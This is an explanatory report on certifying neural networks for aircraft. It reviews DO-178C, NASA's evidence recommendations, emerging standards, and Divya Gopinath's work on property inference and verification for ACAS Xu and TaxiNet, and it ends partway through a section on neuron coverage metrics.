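# Divya Gopinath on assuring and certifying neural networks in aircraft

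## What aircraft certification asks for and where neural networks do not fit

Certification is a regulator's formal acceptance that an aircraft and its systems meet the safety rules. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. A manufacturer gets certification by providing assurance, meaning justified confidence that people can rely on the product. The accepted methods for software assume that engineers specify what a program must do and then write instructions that do it. But a neural network is produced by a training algorithm, which adjusts a large set of numerical weights until the network's outputs match a collection of examples, and nobody writes the resulting logic. Manufacturers want to use neural networks for jobs that conventional code does badly, such as perception in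 poor visibility, but the rules for certifying them are still unfinished.

Divya Gopinath is a researcher with the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. She works on analyzing and verifying deep neural networks, which have several layers of artificial neurons between input and output. She has done nearly all of this work with others, much of it with Corina Păsăreanu, who is also with KBR at Ames.

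*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, May 2024) gives the broadest account of what certification would need. This 14-author NASA report, which Gopinath co-wrote, sets out the evidence that a regulator should expect. Her research papers and talks offer particular methods for producing some of that evidence. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, November 2025), a short ideas paper, proposes using large language models and vision-language models to write requirements and to test perception networks against them.

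### How engineers assure conventional airborne software

The standard guidance is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published jointly in 2011. The FAA and EASA accept it as the way to show that airborne software complies with their regulations.

Before turning to the software, safety engineers consider what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed. Their assessment determines the design assurance level, which runs from A (the most demanding) to E. Higher levels require more evidence from the developer, including greater structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised.

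| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage the developer must reach |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, normally loss of the aircraft | As for level B, and each condition shown to change the outcome of its decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous | As for level C, and every decision taken both ways |
| C | Major | Every statement executed |
| D | Minor | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

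An invented example shows how the pieces connect. Suppose a requirement reads: "When the aircraft is airborne and usable fuel is below 200 kg, the low-fuel warning shall be on; otherwise it shall be off." A programmer implements it in a line such as `warning = OFF; if (airborne && fuel_kg < 200) warning = ON;` and records a link between the requirement and that line. Such documented links, running in both directions, are what engineers call traceability. A tester, working from the requirement and not from the code, then writes three cases:

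1. Airborne with 199 kg: the warning must be on.
2. Airborne with 200 kg: it must be off.
3. On the ground with 199 kg: it must be off.

The first case alone executes every statement, which is enough for level C. Adding the second makes the decision come out both true and false, as level B requires. Adding the third shows that each of the two conditions can change the result while the other stays fixed, which satisfies level A.

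Coverage shows which code the tests never run. If the tests come from the requirements, unrun code means that a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. Coverage would reveal a forgotten branch that silences the warning during maintenance, even though no requirement mentions it and no tester thought to look for it. The chain therefore gives confidence that the software does what the requirements state and little else.

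### Why the chain breaks when behaviour comes from data

Unlike the fuel comparison, a network that uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline is hard to specify in detail. The top-level requirement is still easy to write, for instance that the error must stay below one metre. But no engineer can write out which arrangements of pixels count as a centreline, so the labelled training images take the place of the detailed requirements. Agogino and colleagues treat the data as instances of the requirements on the model's behaviour. Much of Gopinath's technical work starts from the lack of a written specification for the network itself.

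Neural networks also pose a problem for traceability. A reviewer can see which requirement `fuel_kg < 200` implements, but a weight of 0.0371 in the fourth layer doesn't implement any particular requirement. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a 2025 conference paper by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics company, lists this among the main obstacles. Agogino and colleagues call traceability a known gap for high-dimensional data such as images, but consider it readily achievable where the inputs are a few physical quantities such as airspeed, altitude and air temperature. A collision-avoidance network that takes a handful of numbers is therefore much easier to trace than a network that takes camera images.

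Structural coverage fails less obviously, because it becomes too easy to achieve. The code that runs a network is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, and every input passes through all of it, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. The figure would then be the same whether the network had been tested on one image or a million, and it could no longer reveal behaviour that nobody asked for. Researchers have proposed other coverage measures for networks, with mixed results.

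The network that engineers train also differs from the one that flies. They train it on powerful machines, with software that may be unsuitable for an aircraft. They must then move the finished model to a small onboard computer, often after pruning unused parts of it. Agogino and colleagues therefore want performance measured on the model during training, on the finished model, and on its executable form.

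Much of the conventional process still applies. A network in an aircraft sits among ordinary software that prepares its inputs and acts on its outputs, and the program that executes the network is itself ordinary software in many respects. Mavridou and colleagues write in a footnote that DO-178 was not designed for the assurance challenges of components such as deep neural networks. But because autonomous platforms mix AI with traditional parts, they call DO-178 the "mandatory baseline requirement" for safety-critical onboard software that contains no AI. For the AI parts, they look to emerging guidance that would complement DO-178. Their key example is the work of G-34, a committee of the engineering society SAE International.

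"Mandatory" slightly overstates the legal status of DO-178C, which is formally a means of compliance that regulators accept, but the word describes practice well enough. The same paper lists alignment with DO-178C among the benefits of its proposed tools. That benefit concerns generating test cases from formal requirements and recording the link between the two. It does not show that a trained network could itself satisfy DO-178C.

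Regulators largely agree. The FAA states on its *Technical Discipline* page for machine learning that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) notes that a flow-down of requirements may not fully describe behaviour that a system has learned from data.

### The evidence that the 2024 NASA report calls for

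Agogino and colleagues wrote their report to inform the FAA and the industry committees that draft standards. They analyse the "machine learnt component", or learning-enabled component, which consists of one or more trained models and the ordinary code around them. Such a component is fit for purpose if it contributes correctly to the aircraft's functions and does not cause or contribute to a dangerous failure. They define evidence as a product of development or testing accompanied by a statement of fact that somebody else can check. For example, a test log would count as evidence only if it came with a claim such as "the error stayed below one metre on all 5,000 images".

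Two properties of the model matter most. One is generalizability, the capacity to perform as required on inputs from the intended conditions that were not used during development. Engineers estimate it through the generalization gap, which is the difference between the model's average error over everything it will encounter in use (R) and its average error on the training data (R_train). Nobody knows R, so engineers estimate it with a separate test set. This works only if the test data are independent of the training data, both come from the same distribution, and that distribution matches operation. A network trained on clear afternoons and tested on other clear afternoons may show a tiny gap, but that gap doesn't measure how the network performs in rain at dusk. Agogino and colleagues therefore say that performance on the test data *may* approximate performance in use, and that data gathered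 in service may confirm it.

The report compares several definitions of robustness from earlier documents and settles on a broad one, in which a model is robust when it keeps its intended behaviour under bounded variation in its input. For a classifier f and an input x, the usual local version is that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within a distance ε of x. For a model that outputs a number, the output may change by no more than a set tolerance. Robustness cannot hold everywhere, because a classifier has to change its answer somewhere between "runway" and "taxiway". Engineers must therefore also specify the regions where they require it.

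Both properties depend on the data. A dataset is representative if it has the same characteristics as the population it stands for, in the same proportions. The report also calls for data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and these requirements can conflict. If one landing in a thousand involves an obstacle on the runway, a representative dataset contains very few obstacles, and a network trained on it may learn to answer "clear" every time. A balanced dataset, with equal numbers of clear and obstructed runways, corrects that but is biased by the report's definition. The report acknowledges the conflict and calls this bias desirable in classification problems, but gives no rule for how much of it to introduce.

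They then sort the evidence into six classes, which they say FAA policy work inspired.

The developer describes the component's operating context, called the operational design domain, using parameters such as weather or time of day. This domain is the range of conditions and inputs for which the component is meant to work. The evidence includes links from the model's parameters to those of the component and the system, and an account of edge and corner cases at the limits of the domain and of inputs outside it. Engineers can build scenarios of use and simulate them to check whether performance in each meets its safety target.

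When engineers can write requirements in a formal language, software can analyse them before anyone trains a network. One such analysis checks realizability, which means that for every input the environment might supply, some output meets all the requirements at once. If the requirements are not realizable, the analysis gives a counterexample. Realizability is a stronger condition than consistency, and it is hard to check when the component involves non-linear behaviour.

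**Data.** Somebody has to verify that the region labelled "runway" in each image contains a runway, and that the dataset covers the operational design domain. The authors also suggest borrowing a coverage metric from requirements-based testing. It splits a formal requirement into obligations, each meant to show how one basic condition contributes to meeting the requirement. Each input-output pair in the dataset counts as a small test, and an obligation that no pair satisfies points to missing data. A model checker, a program that searches a system's possible behaviours, can generate the missing cases, but for a camera network somebody would still have to find or make a matching image.

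Performance requirements should set a bound on error, so that each output counts as either correct or a failure. Developers must also show that the metric they report suits the problem and follows from the higher-level requirements. The paper concedes that the usual metrics are hard to relate to safety objectives, a difficulty that also arises at the level of the whole aircraft.

Some failures are best handled in the system architecture, outside the model. A runtime monitor, which separately checks the component while it runs, can block inputs that fall outside the operational design domain or switch control to a simpler backup that engineers have assured by conventional means. The monitor must not disrupt the system.

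The report draws most directly on Gopinath's joint papers when it discusses verification. The methods include extracting rules that link patterns of neuron activity in a trained network to properties of its output, using these rules to guide tests, and counting how often a property holds across the possible inputs. Another technique, adaptive stress testing, uses machine learning to search a simulator for conditions that make the component fail.

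DO-178C states objectives for each level, and a developer can tell when the work is complete. Agogino and colleagues instead list six classes of evidence that are relevant and, in their view, necessary. They say they have not determined how much evidence would be sufficient for a component of a given criticality, and they do not address how to determine that criticality. Both questions were under consideration for a later revision. Until they are answered, an applicant with evidence in all six classes would not know whether it was enough for level C, let alone level A.

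The report's technical scope is also narrow. It covers only static feedforward networks trained offline on labelled examples. In these networks, information flows only from input to output, and the weights stay fixed after training. The report excludes reinforcement learning and systems that keep learning in flight. According to the report, its list is not comprehensive, the reasoning that links each item of evidence to the assurance it supports is still implicit, and nobody had yet applied all of its suggestions to a single real aircraft function. It proposes trying this on a low-criticality system.

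### Standards and regulators' guidance in late 2026

A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International (whose half is called G-34), formed in 2019, is writing a standard meant to fill the gap left by DO-178C. The standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee first set out where existing standards fall short, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). Its draft standard would add "learning assurance" to the existing process, a set of activities for data, training and model verification that connects to DO-178C at the point where the model becomes software.

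Progress has been slow. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide presentation by the committee, gave a publication target of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A companion document of use cases had a target of June 2027.

According to the committee's slides, the first issue of the standard will cover only supervised learning with models that do not adapt in service. Developers may not use it if the safety assessment assigns level A or B, the levels for functions whose failure would be catastrophic or hazardous. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee had not agreed on initial guidance for those two levels, and that EASA also planned at first to accept only applications without machine-learning items at those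 levels.

EASA has gone furthest towards formal rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which responds to the European Union's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses. A planned second proposal would apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a new draft of its concept paper, the technical guidance behind the rules, for comment until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which a human may supervise remotely or not be present at all.

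The FAA set out principles in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, but has otherwise worked case by case, encouraging companies to bring forward small projects and agree with the agency on how to show compliance for each. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins Aerospace, describe that company's project as a pathfinder. Collins built a compact neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, and the FAA approved a means of compliance for it at level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that novel machine-learning algorithms can pass through existing processes. The project does show this for advisory functions with a pilot in the loop, but DO-178C requires no structural coverage at level D, so the project did not test one of the steps that fail for neural networks. The FAA had no broader policy out for consultation on 28 September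 2026, when its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts.

The two regulators also differ over what an applicant should prove. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is uneasy about the draft standard's emphasis on how developers build a model, and would prefer evidence about the finished model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to changes in input and the completeness of its data. The 2024 NASA report is compatible with either approach because it attaches checkable claims about the model to the stages of a development process.

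Earlier FAA-sponsored work on the Overarching Properties goes further in the same direction. Instead of meeting DO-178C's list of objectives, an applicant would argue that the product has three properties. The NASA researcher C. Michael Holloway explained these in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (2019). Intent means that the defined behaviour is the behaviour people want. Correctness means that the implementation matches that definition under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the implementation beyond the definition has no unacceptable effect. The scheme is attractive for neural networks because none of the properties is defined in terms of lines of code. However, all three refer to a defined intended behaviour, and nobody has managed to write a complete definition for a network that takes pixels as input.

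## Inferring and proving properties of a trained network

Proving that software meets a requirement takes a statement describing the inputs and another describing the output that must follow. Experts have written both for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its neural-network version consists of 45 networks that take a few physical quantities, such as the distance and speed of an intruding aircraft, and recommend a turn. Agogino and colleagues quote one of the experts' ten properties. If the intruder is slow and more than about 55,948 feet away, and the drone is flying fast, the network must output "clear of conflict" (no turn needed).

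The first statement is missing for a network that takes images, as with the runway centreline. Agogino and colleagues give the example of a handwritten digit classifier, which must score 9 highest for "all images of digit 9", but nobody can define that set in terms of pixel values. A verification tool therefore has no set of inputs to check, and tests reveal little about nines outside the collected data.

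Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed taking the missing half from inside the network. They describe a state of the inner neurons that many images of a 9 share, rather than describing pixels. The method became a tool called Prophecy. Users of the first prototype had to edit its code, and Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, replaced it with a version that runs from the command line. They demonstrated the tool at ICSE, a software engineering conference, in April 2026.

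### From neuron activations to a rule

Most of the networks in this work use ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or 0 if it is not. The neuron is "on" in the first case and "off" in the second. An activation rule has the form σ ⇒ P, where σ fixes some neurons as on or off and P is a property of the output, such as "the answer is 9". Prophecy finds such rules in four steps:

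1. It runs the network on a large data set, records which neurons in a chosen layer are on, and notes whether each output has property P.
2. It trains a decision tree to predict P from the on/off values. Each path through the tree is a candidate rule.
3. It discards every path to which the data contain an exception, and ranks the others by support, the number of inputs in the data that satisfy the rule.
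4. It passes a rule to a solver, a program that searches for an input that satisfies σ but violates P. If the solver establishes that no such input exists, the rule is proved. If the solver runs out of time, developers can still score the rule on data they had set aside.

The 2019 paper illustrates this with a tiny network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden layers of two neurons each (the letters are simplified here):

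- First layer: a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- Second layer: c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b) and d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b)
- Outputs: y₁ = c − d and y₂ = d − c

The network answers "class 1" when y₁ is greater than y₂. For the input (1, −1), a is 2 and b is 0, so c is 1 and d is 0. The outputs are 1 and −1, and the answer is class 1. The data set has five inputs:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | a | b | y₁ | Class 1? |
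|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 1 (on) | 0 (off) | 0.5 | Yes |
| (1, −1) | 2 (on) | 0 (off) | 1 | Yes |
| (1, 0) | 1 (on) | 1 (on) | 0.3 | Yes |
| (4, 3) | 1 (on) | 7 (on) | −0.2 | No |
| (0, 1) | 0 (off) | 1 (on) | −0.1 | No |

Both inputs with a on and b off belong to class 1, so the tree yields the rule "a on and b off ⇒ class 1". The inputs with both neurons on are split between classes, so they yield no rule.

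Proving the rule for inputs beyond the five examples takes a little algebra. If a is on, then x₁ − x₂ is positive. If b is off, it contributes nothing to the second layer, so c equals 0.5(x₁ − x₂), which is positive, and d is 0. Therefore y₁ is positive, y₂ is negative, and the answer is class 1. The rule holds for every point in the wedge where x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. It doesn't capture all of class 1, since (1, 0) is also in class 1 but lies outside the wedge.

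A rule that fixes every neuron up to some layer describes a single flat-sided region like this wedge. In a real network, such regions tend to be tiny. A rule that fixes only neurons in a deeper layer covers many of these regions and can group inputs that look quite different. On the digit classifier, Gopinath and colleagues found that rules about deeper layers grouped images of the same digit written in different styles.

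The 2025 version also accepts thresholds on neuron values and replaces Reluplex with a newer solver, Marabou. In 15 seconds, Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 that 4,332 training images satisfied. On test images, the rule picked out 78% of the correctly classified fives and made no mistakes. Marabou only partly proved a rule for the digit 2, ruling out confusion with six other digits but running out of time on the remaining three.

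The tool proves a rule only within a limited range, rather than for every image that satisfies it. It finds the lowest and highest value of each pixel across the supporting images, does the same for their neuron values, and has Marabou search only within both sets of ranges. If the proof fails, the tool narrows the neuron values to those of one image. If that fails too, it also fixes the pixels, and the proof cannot fail because only one image is left. The digit 5 proof succeeded at the first and widest stage, but users have to check which stage a result came from.

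### Proofs on the collision-avoidance network

For ACAS Xu, Gopinath and colleagues (2019) analysed one of the 45 networks, with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, using 384,221 labelled inputs. The decision trees produced 25 rules in about four and a half minutes. One rule, on the fifth layer, predicted "clear of conflict" and covered 109,417 inputs, or 28% of the data. The team used Reluplex to prove a version of this rule within five minutes, after two rounds of adding conditions on more neurons. Those conditions made the rule narrower, so the 28% figure applies only to the original version. The team also proved 3,600 narrower rules that fix every neuron up to that layer, at about a minute each.

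They then translated some rules back into physical quantities. In one case, the intruder is directly behind the drone, 48,608 feet away and flying in nearly the opposite direction. They found that neither aircraft's speed affects the advisory in this case, which makes sense because the two are flying apart. Domain experts confirmed that the property was valid and that they had not known about it.

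The rules also helped prove properties that the experts had written beforehand. Each has the form A ⇒ B, where A is a range of inputs and B is the required advisory. Reluplex normally has to analyze the whole network at once. With a suitable rule condition σ at the fifth layer, it can prove A ⇒ σ on the first five layers and σ ⇒ B on the rest, which together imply A ⇒ B.

| Property | Direct proof | Proof using σ |
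|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 2 | Unfinished after 12 hours | 1 hour, plus parallel jobs of up to 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | 5 hours | 6 minutes, plus parallel jobs of up to 1 hour 30 minutes |

Only property 1 followed the simple two-part scheme, and even there the team had to fix 48 of the 50 neurons in the fifth layer before σ implied B. For property 2, on which Reluplex had timed out after half a day, σ covered only 5,276 of the 7,618 relevant training inputs. The team therefore split the problem into cases. They proved B separately for each activation pattern of the covered inputs, then divided up the rest of A and checked the pieces in parallel, which completed the proof. The times for parallel jobs are those of the slowest job, so the total computation was larger. In *SafeDNN*, a set of slides on the group's project, Păsăreanu presents the two-part scheme and the proof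 of property 2 together, which makes the result sound simpler than it was.

### Networks that take camera images

The aviation test case for image inputs is TaxiNet, an experimental network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway or taxiway centreline, as a distance in metres and an angle in degrees. In *Case Study*, Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues analysed an industry partner's version. They defined estimates as correct if they were within 1 metre and 5 degrees of the truth, and as safe if the estimated distance was at most 10 metres and the estimated angle at most 90 degrees.

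From 13,885 images, the team extracted 396 rules for correct outputs and 418 for incorrect ones. One rule, supported by 1,792 images, states that if five particular neurons are off, the distance is accurate to within a metre. Marabou could not handle this network's convolutions and smooth activation functions, so they had to rely on statistics from 2,777 further images. On those images, the rules for correct outputs had very good precision, and the rules for incorrect outputs had precision above 70%.

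For proofs they used TinyNet, a much smaller network for the same task, which shrinks each picture to 128 brightness values. They took runs of consecutive images that satisfied the same rule and used Marabou to check whether the estimate could exceed 10 metres anywhere in a box around each run. They proved that it could not for 33 of 111 runs of at least five images. In a separate set of 58 runs, Marabou found counterexamples for 19. The team converted these counterexamples back into full-size pictures, and 17 still satisfied the rule, so developers could use them for debugging.

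Some of the proofs would have worked without the rule in the formula. But the team could not prove anything when they drew boxes around random sequences of safe images, so the rules at least helped them choose where to draw the boxes.

The property is weak because it limits the network's estimate, not its error. A network that always reported 0 metres would satisfy it, even with the aircraft about to leave the runway. The industry network satisfies it automatically because its code keeps the outputs within 10 metres and 90 degrees. Kadron and colleagues did not try to prove that the estimates are correct. Nobody has the true position for every possible image in the box, which such a proof would require.

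Gopinath and colleagues (2025) also tried Prophecy on a much larger model, CLIP, which matches pictures with captions. CLIP sorted pictures of cars and trucks with 98% accuracy, and the researchers looked for rules that predict when it is right. They used 400 correctly classified pictures and 97 misclassified ones, with 263,168 neuron values for each. The rules made no mistakes on the training pictures. On the test pictures, CLIP was right on 67% of those that satisfied the rule for correct answers. But the reported scores imply a test set of 100 correct and 49 incorrect answers, so picking pictures at random would also have given 67%. The rule for incorrect answers caught 4 of the 49 errors. The researchers see potential in these rules, but the results mainly show that Prophecy can process a model of this size. They report no proofs for CLIP.

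### Checking regions and estimating probabilities

Most other verification work checks local robustness around a single input, so a solver's proof for one picture doesn't carry over to the next. Checking many points isn't enough either, because a reasonable distance ε differs from point to point, and some points lie near a genuine boundary between classes. A small pixel distance also excludes many changes that occur in real camera images. Haze changes many pixels at once, so Agogino and colleagues describe a separate tool, DeepCert, for verifying robustness to haze, blur and changes in contrast.

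In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) used labelled data to choose whole regions to check. Their algorithm groups the inputs into clusters and keeps splitting any cluster that contains more than one label. Each cluster then defines a ball around its centre, with a radius equal to the average distance of its members from the centre. They assume that everything inside the ball should have the same label, and a solver searches for exceptions, one wrong label at a time. The solver may therefore prove that the network never outputs "strong left" in a region, even if it can't rule out other errors there.

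On one ACAS Xu network this gave 7,100 clusters with more than one member. Gopinath and colleagues checked the 40 densest, with a limit of 12 hours each, and proved 18 safe against every wrong label. Six clusters produced counterexamples. In four of these, some counterexamples passed a stricter check the network's developers suggested, and experts judged them valid but unimportant. On the digit classifier, none of the ten densest clusters was completely safe.

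The 18 proofs cover only part of each cluster. The team built the clusters using ordinary straight-line distance, which Reluplex cannot represent, so the solver searched a smaller diamond-shaped region inside each ball. With five inputs, the diamond fills about 5% of the ball. The method also depends on representative data. The paper acknowledges that if the data are poor, a cluster's label and the network's output can match but both be wrong.

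Since most networks fail somewhere, a yes-or-no answer is often uninformative. One counterexample doesn't show whether failures are common. Random sampling gives a better indication of how common they are, but Păsăreanu, Converse and colleagues warn in *On the probabilistic analysis of neural networks* that it may underestimate the effect of improbable inputs.

Converse, Filieri and colleagues, in *Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks*, instead compute bounds on the probability of an output of interest, such as a failure. Their tool, SpaceScanner, runs the network on a sample input and records the complete on/off pattern of its neurons, which defines a flat-sided region of inputs. It skips later samples that fall into a region it has already explored. It then calculates how much of each region leads to the output of interest and divides the total by the volume of the whole input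 domain, weighting inputs if some are more likely than others. Suppose the explored regions fill 90% of the domain and failures occupy 2% of it. The failure probability is then between 2% and 12%, because the unexplored 10% might contain no failures or only failures, and further exploration narrows this range.

According to Păsăreanu, analysis with SpaceScanner showed that the ACAS Xu network was highly robust for "clear of conflict" but more vulnerable for three of the four turn advisories. Sampling gave similar figures overall but missed some cases where the probability of an error was above zero. The bounds are reliable only if the assumed distribution of inputs is accurate, which for a drone requires knowing how often each kind of encounter occurs. Later papers that continue this work with different mathematics include *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using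 Branch and Bound* (2024) and *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (2026).

A related tool, *NEUROSPF* (Usman, Noller and colleagues, 2021), translates a trained network into a Java program so that Symbolic PathFinder, an existing tool for analysing software, can treat the network's inputs or weights as unknowns. Engineers can use NEUROSPF to generate tests, find adversarial examples or repair a network. Păsăreanu's slides list it under both ICSE 2021 and that year's FoMLAS, a workshop on formal methods for autonomous systems that use machine learning.

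### Proved rules as certification evidence

A proved activation rule fits the 2024 NASA report's definition of evidence, because the claim is definite and another engineer can rerun the solver. Its value for certification depends on which requirement it supports. For ACAS Xu, the requirement was already stated in terms of distances and speeds, and the rules made it easier to prove. In that case the proof is direct evidence about the trained model, although the executable version on the aircraft would need its own check.

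For a camera network, the proof covers every input in the searched region that puts the chosen neurons into the required state, but it doesn't identify which real scenes those inputs include. Suppose the rule is "if these twelve neurons are on, the answer is runway". An assessor would want to know whether it covers a runway in rain at dusk, and whether a wet taxiway can switch on the same neurons, because the proof would then guarantee a wrong answer. The supporting images are examples of what the rule covers, but they don't show where its coverage ends. Gopinath and others have tried to tie rules to named visual features, which would help answer these questions.

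The researchers are fairly cautious about certification. Kadron and colleagues write of "potential certification" and leave measures of confidence and coverage to future work. In *Understanding and Verifying Neural Networks*, the abstract of a talk under her name alone, Gopinath (2021) lists explanation, debugging and formal guarantees among the uses of Prophecy, but does not mention certification.

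Alwyn Goodloe of NASA's Langley Research Center doubts that verification tools address the main problem. Goodloe's slides, *Assurance of Conventional and Machine Learning Systems*, separate two uses of machine learning. In the first, conventional software would also work but machine learning is cheaper or better, so engineers can derive a specification. In the second, nobody knows how to build the system conventionally, and the only specification is a large, high-dimensional data set. Goodloe names Reluplex and several similar tools and concludes that none of them really helps with the second use. The slides don't mention Prophecy.

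The results so far largely support Goodloe's view. The strongest proofs concern ACAS Xu, which belongs to the first group, while the TaxiNet proofs concern a small substitute network and a property that has little to do with accuracy. Property inference does supply a precise condition to check where nobody could write one, which a solver alone does not. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2025), which is independent of the NASA group, similarly argues that neighbourhoods around data points are too restrictive a specification for unseen inputs, and uses patterns of neuron activation instead.

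But Prophecy derives its condition from the trained network and the collected data. If the data contain no wet taxiways, neither the rule nor its proof will show that they are missing. The ACAS Xu experts could look at a range of distances and angles and decide whether the advisory was right. Nobody can yet do the same with a list of neurons, so Goodloe's objection still applies to networks that take images.

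## Tracing requirements to a network and measuring test coverage

Requirements for a taxiing aircraft refer to centrelines, shadows and rain, but a perception network receives only pixel values. Mavridou and colleagues call this mismatch the semantic gap. Their example is the requirement "Always detect pedestrians". Any engineer understands it, but a reviewer cannot find anything in the pixels or the weights that represents a pedestrian.

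Traceability breaks down between the data and the operational design domain, and again between the requirements and the trained network. Agogino and colleagues call the first of these a "known gap". Airspeed is itself a parameter of the domain, so developers can sort their data by airspeed and see which part of the range is missing. But they can't sort photographs by a condition such as "wet surface" until somebody labels them. To link the requirements to the trained network, Agogino and colleagues suggest extracting features from inside the network.

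### Replacing a feature with a rule about neurons

Gopinath, Lungeanu and colleagues (2023) make this suggestion in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*. They observe that early layers tend to detect features of an image and later layers use those features to compute the output. If so, some state of the neurons in the later layers should correspond to "centreline present", and engineers could use that state to translate the phrase.

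They tried this on TaxiNet. After talking with domain experts, they chose ten features, including the centreline, shadows, skid marks, weather and time of day. They labelled 450 images by hand, using half to find rules and half to check them. They mined the rules with decision trees, as Prophecy does, but each tree predicted a feature of the image instead of a property of the output. Each rule sets limits on a few neurons in one of the last layers.

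Suppose the written requirement is: "If the centreline is visible, the estimated distance from it must be at most 10 metres." The translation then goes as follows (the neurons and thresholds are invented, and the real rule has four conditions):

1. Requirement: centreline visible ⇒ estimate at most 10 m
2. Rule from the labelled images: neuron 12 above 0.8 and neuron 40 at most 0.3 ⇒ centreline visible
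3. Translated requirement: neuron 12 above 0.8 and neuron 40 at most 0.3 ⇒ estimate at most 10 m

The third line refers only to numbers that the network computes, so a solver can search for an exception to it.

Gopinath and colleagues left this last step on TaxiNet, verification with Marabou, to future work. The obstacles that Kadron and colleagues met would remain: Marabou cannot handle the industry network, the 10-metre limit is trivial for it, and checking a limit on the error requires the true distance for every image. Features might make up for the missing distances. For example, a requirement could be "if the aircraft is left of the centreline, the estimate must also place it on the left". The feature indicates which side the aircraft is on, so the solver only has to check the sign of the output.

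### How well the rules match the features

A rule's precision is the share of the images satisfying it that show the feature. Its recall is the share of the images showing the feature that satisfy the rule. The table gives results for some of the TaxiNet rules on the half of the images kept for checking.

| Feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Centreline present | 93% | 100% |
| Centreline absent | 100% | 12% |
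| Shadow present | 100% | 69% |
| Dark skid marks | 94% | 44% |
| Position: left | 100% | 75% |
| Position: on | 14% | 46% |
| Heading: towards | 74% | 17% |

A proof of the translated requirement would cover the inputs that satisfy the neuron condition, within the range the solver searched. It would extend to the written requirement only if every image with a visible centreline also satisfied that condition. Recall measures the share of those images that do. Precision matters less, because if some images without a centreline also satisfy the condition, the proof covers more than the requirement needs.

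However, the method favours precision over recall. Gopinath and colleagues accept only rules that have no exceptions in the first half of the images, then choose the one with the highest recall. A proof that relied on the shadow rule would therefore leave out about three in ten images with shadows, and one that relied on the rule for an absent centreline would leave out almost nine in ten images without a centreline. They point out that using several rules for each feature would improve coverage.

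The rule for a visible centreline missed no cases in the images used to check it, but this evidence is only statistical. If 200 of those images showed a centreline, zero misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 1.5%, even if the images were independent samples of real operation. They were not, because they all showed cloudy daytime conditions.

The 93% precision is also less impressive than it looks, because a rule that accepts every image would have a precision of 89% if 200 of 225 images show a centreline. With the same split, 93% would mean that the rule accepted 15 of the 25 images without a centreline, which matters to anyone using it to label or filter images.

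Heat maps of the pixels that most affected the neurons in the "centreline present" rule highlighted the centreline, which gives the rules some independent support. The team used the rules to label 2,000 test images and found that TaxiNet was inaccurate on those with shadows or dark skid marks, so developers could collect more such images for retraining. The rules did worse on YOLOv4-Tiny, a road-scene detector, with recall between 20% and 59%.

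In a replication also titled *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) could not repeat the TaxiNet experiment because the network belongs to Boeing. They rewrote the code and tested it on handwritten digits and images of lymphoma. On the first two networks they tried, precision was above 98% for every feature, and recall averaged 60% for digits and 46% for lymphoma. With other networks for the same tasks, recall rose to more than 80% and precision hardly changed.

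But the features in the replication were the classes the networks had been trained to recognise, or groups of them, such as "0, 6, 8 or 9" for a circle, so it is unsurprising that the last layers separate them well. A shadow on a runway is harder to separate, because nobody trained TaxiNet to report shadows. The replication therefore shows that the procedure works on other networks, but gives little evidence about features like those in an aviation requirement. A follow-up, *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026), extends the method to ensembles of rules.

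### Coverage of neurons, rules and features

Code coverage reveals little about a network, so researchers have defined coverage over neurons instead. Agogino and colleagues describe several versions. In the simplest, neuron coverage, a test suite covers a neuron if at least one test raises the neuron's output above a threshold such as zero.

Another version adapts modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the DO-178C criterion for level A software. It treats a neuron as the decision and the neurons in the previous layer as the conditions. For neuron i in one layer and neuron j in the next, the suite needs two tests between which i and j both change while every other neuron in i's layer stays the same. Each of the two neurons can change in sign or in value, which gives four variants.

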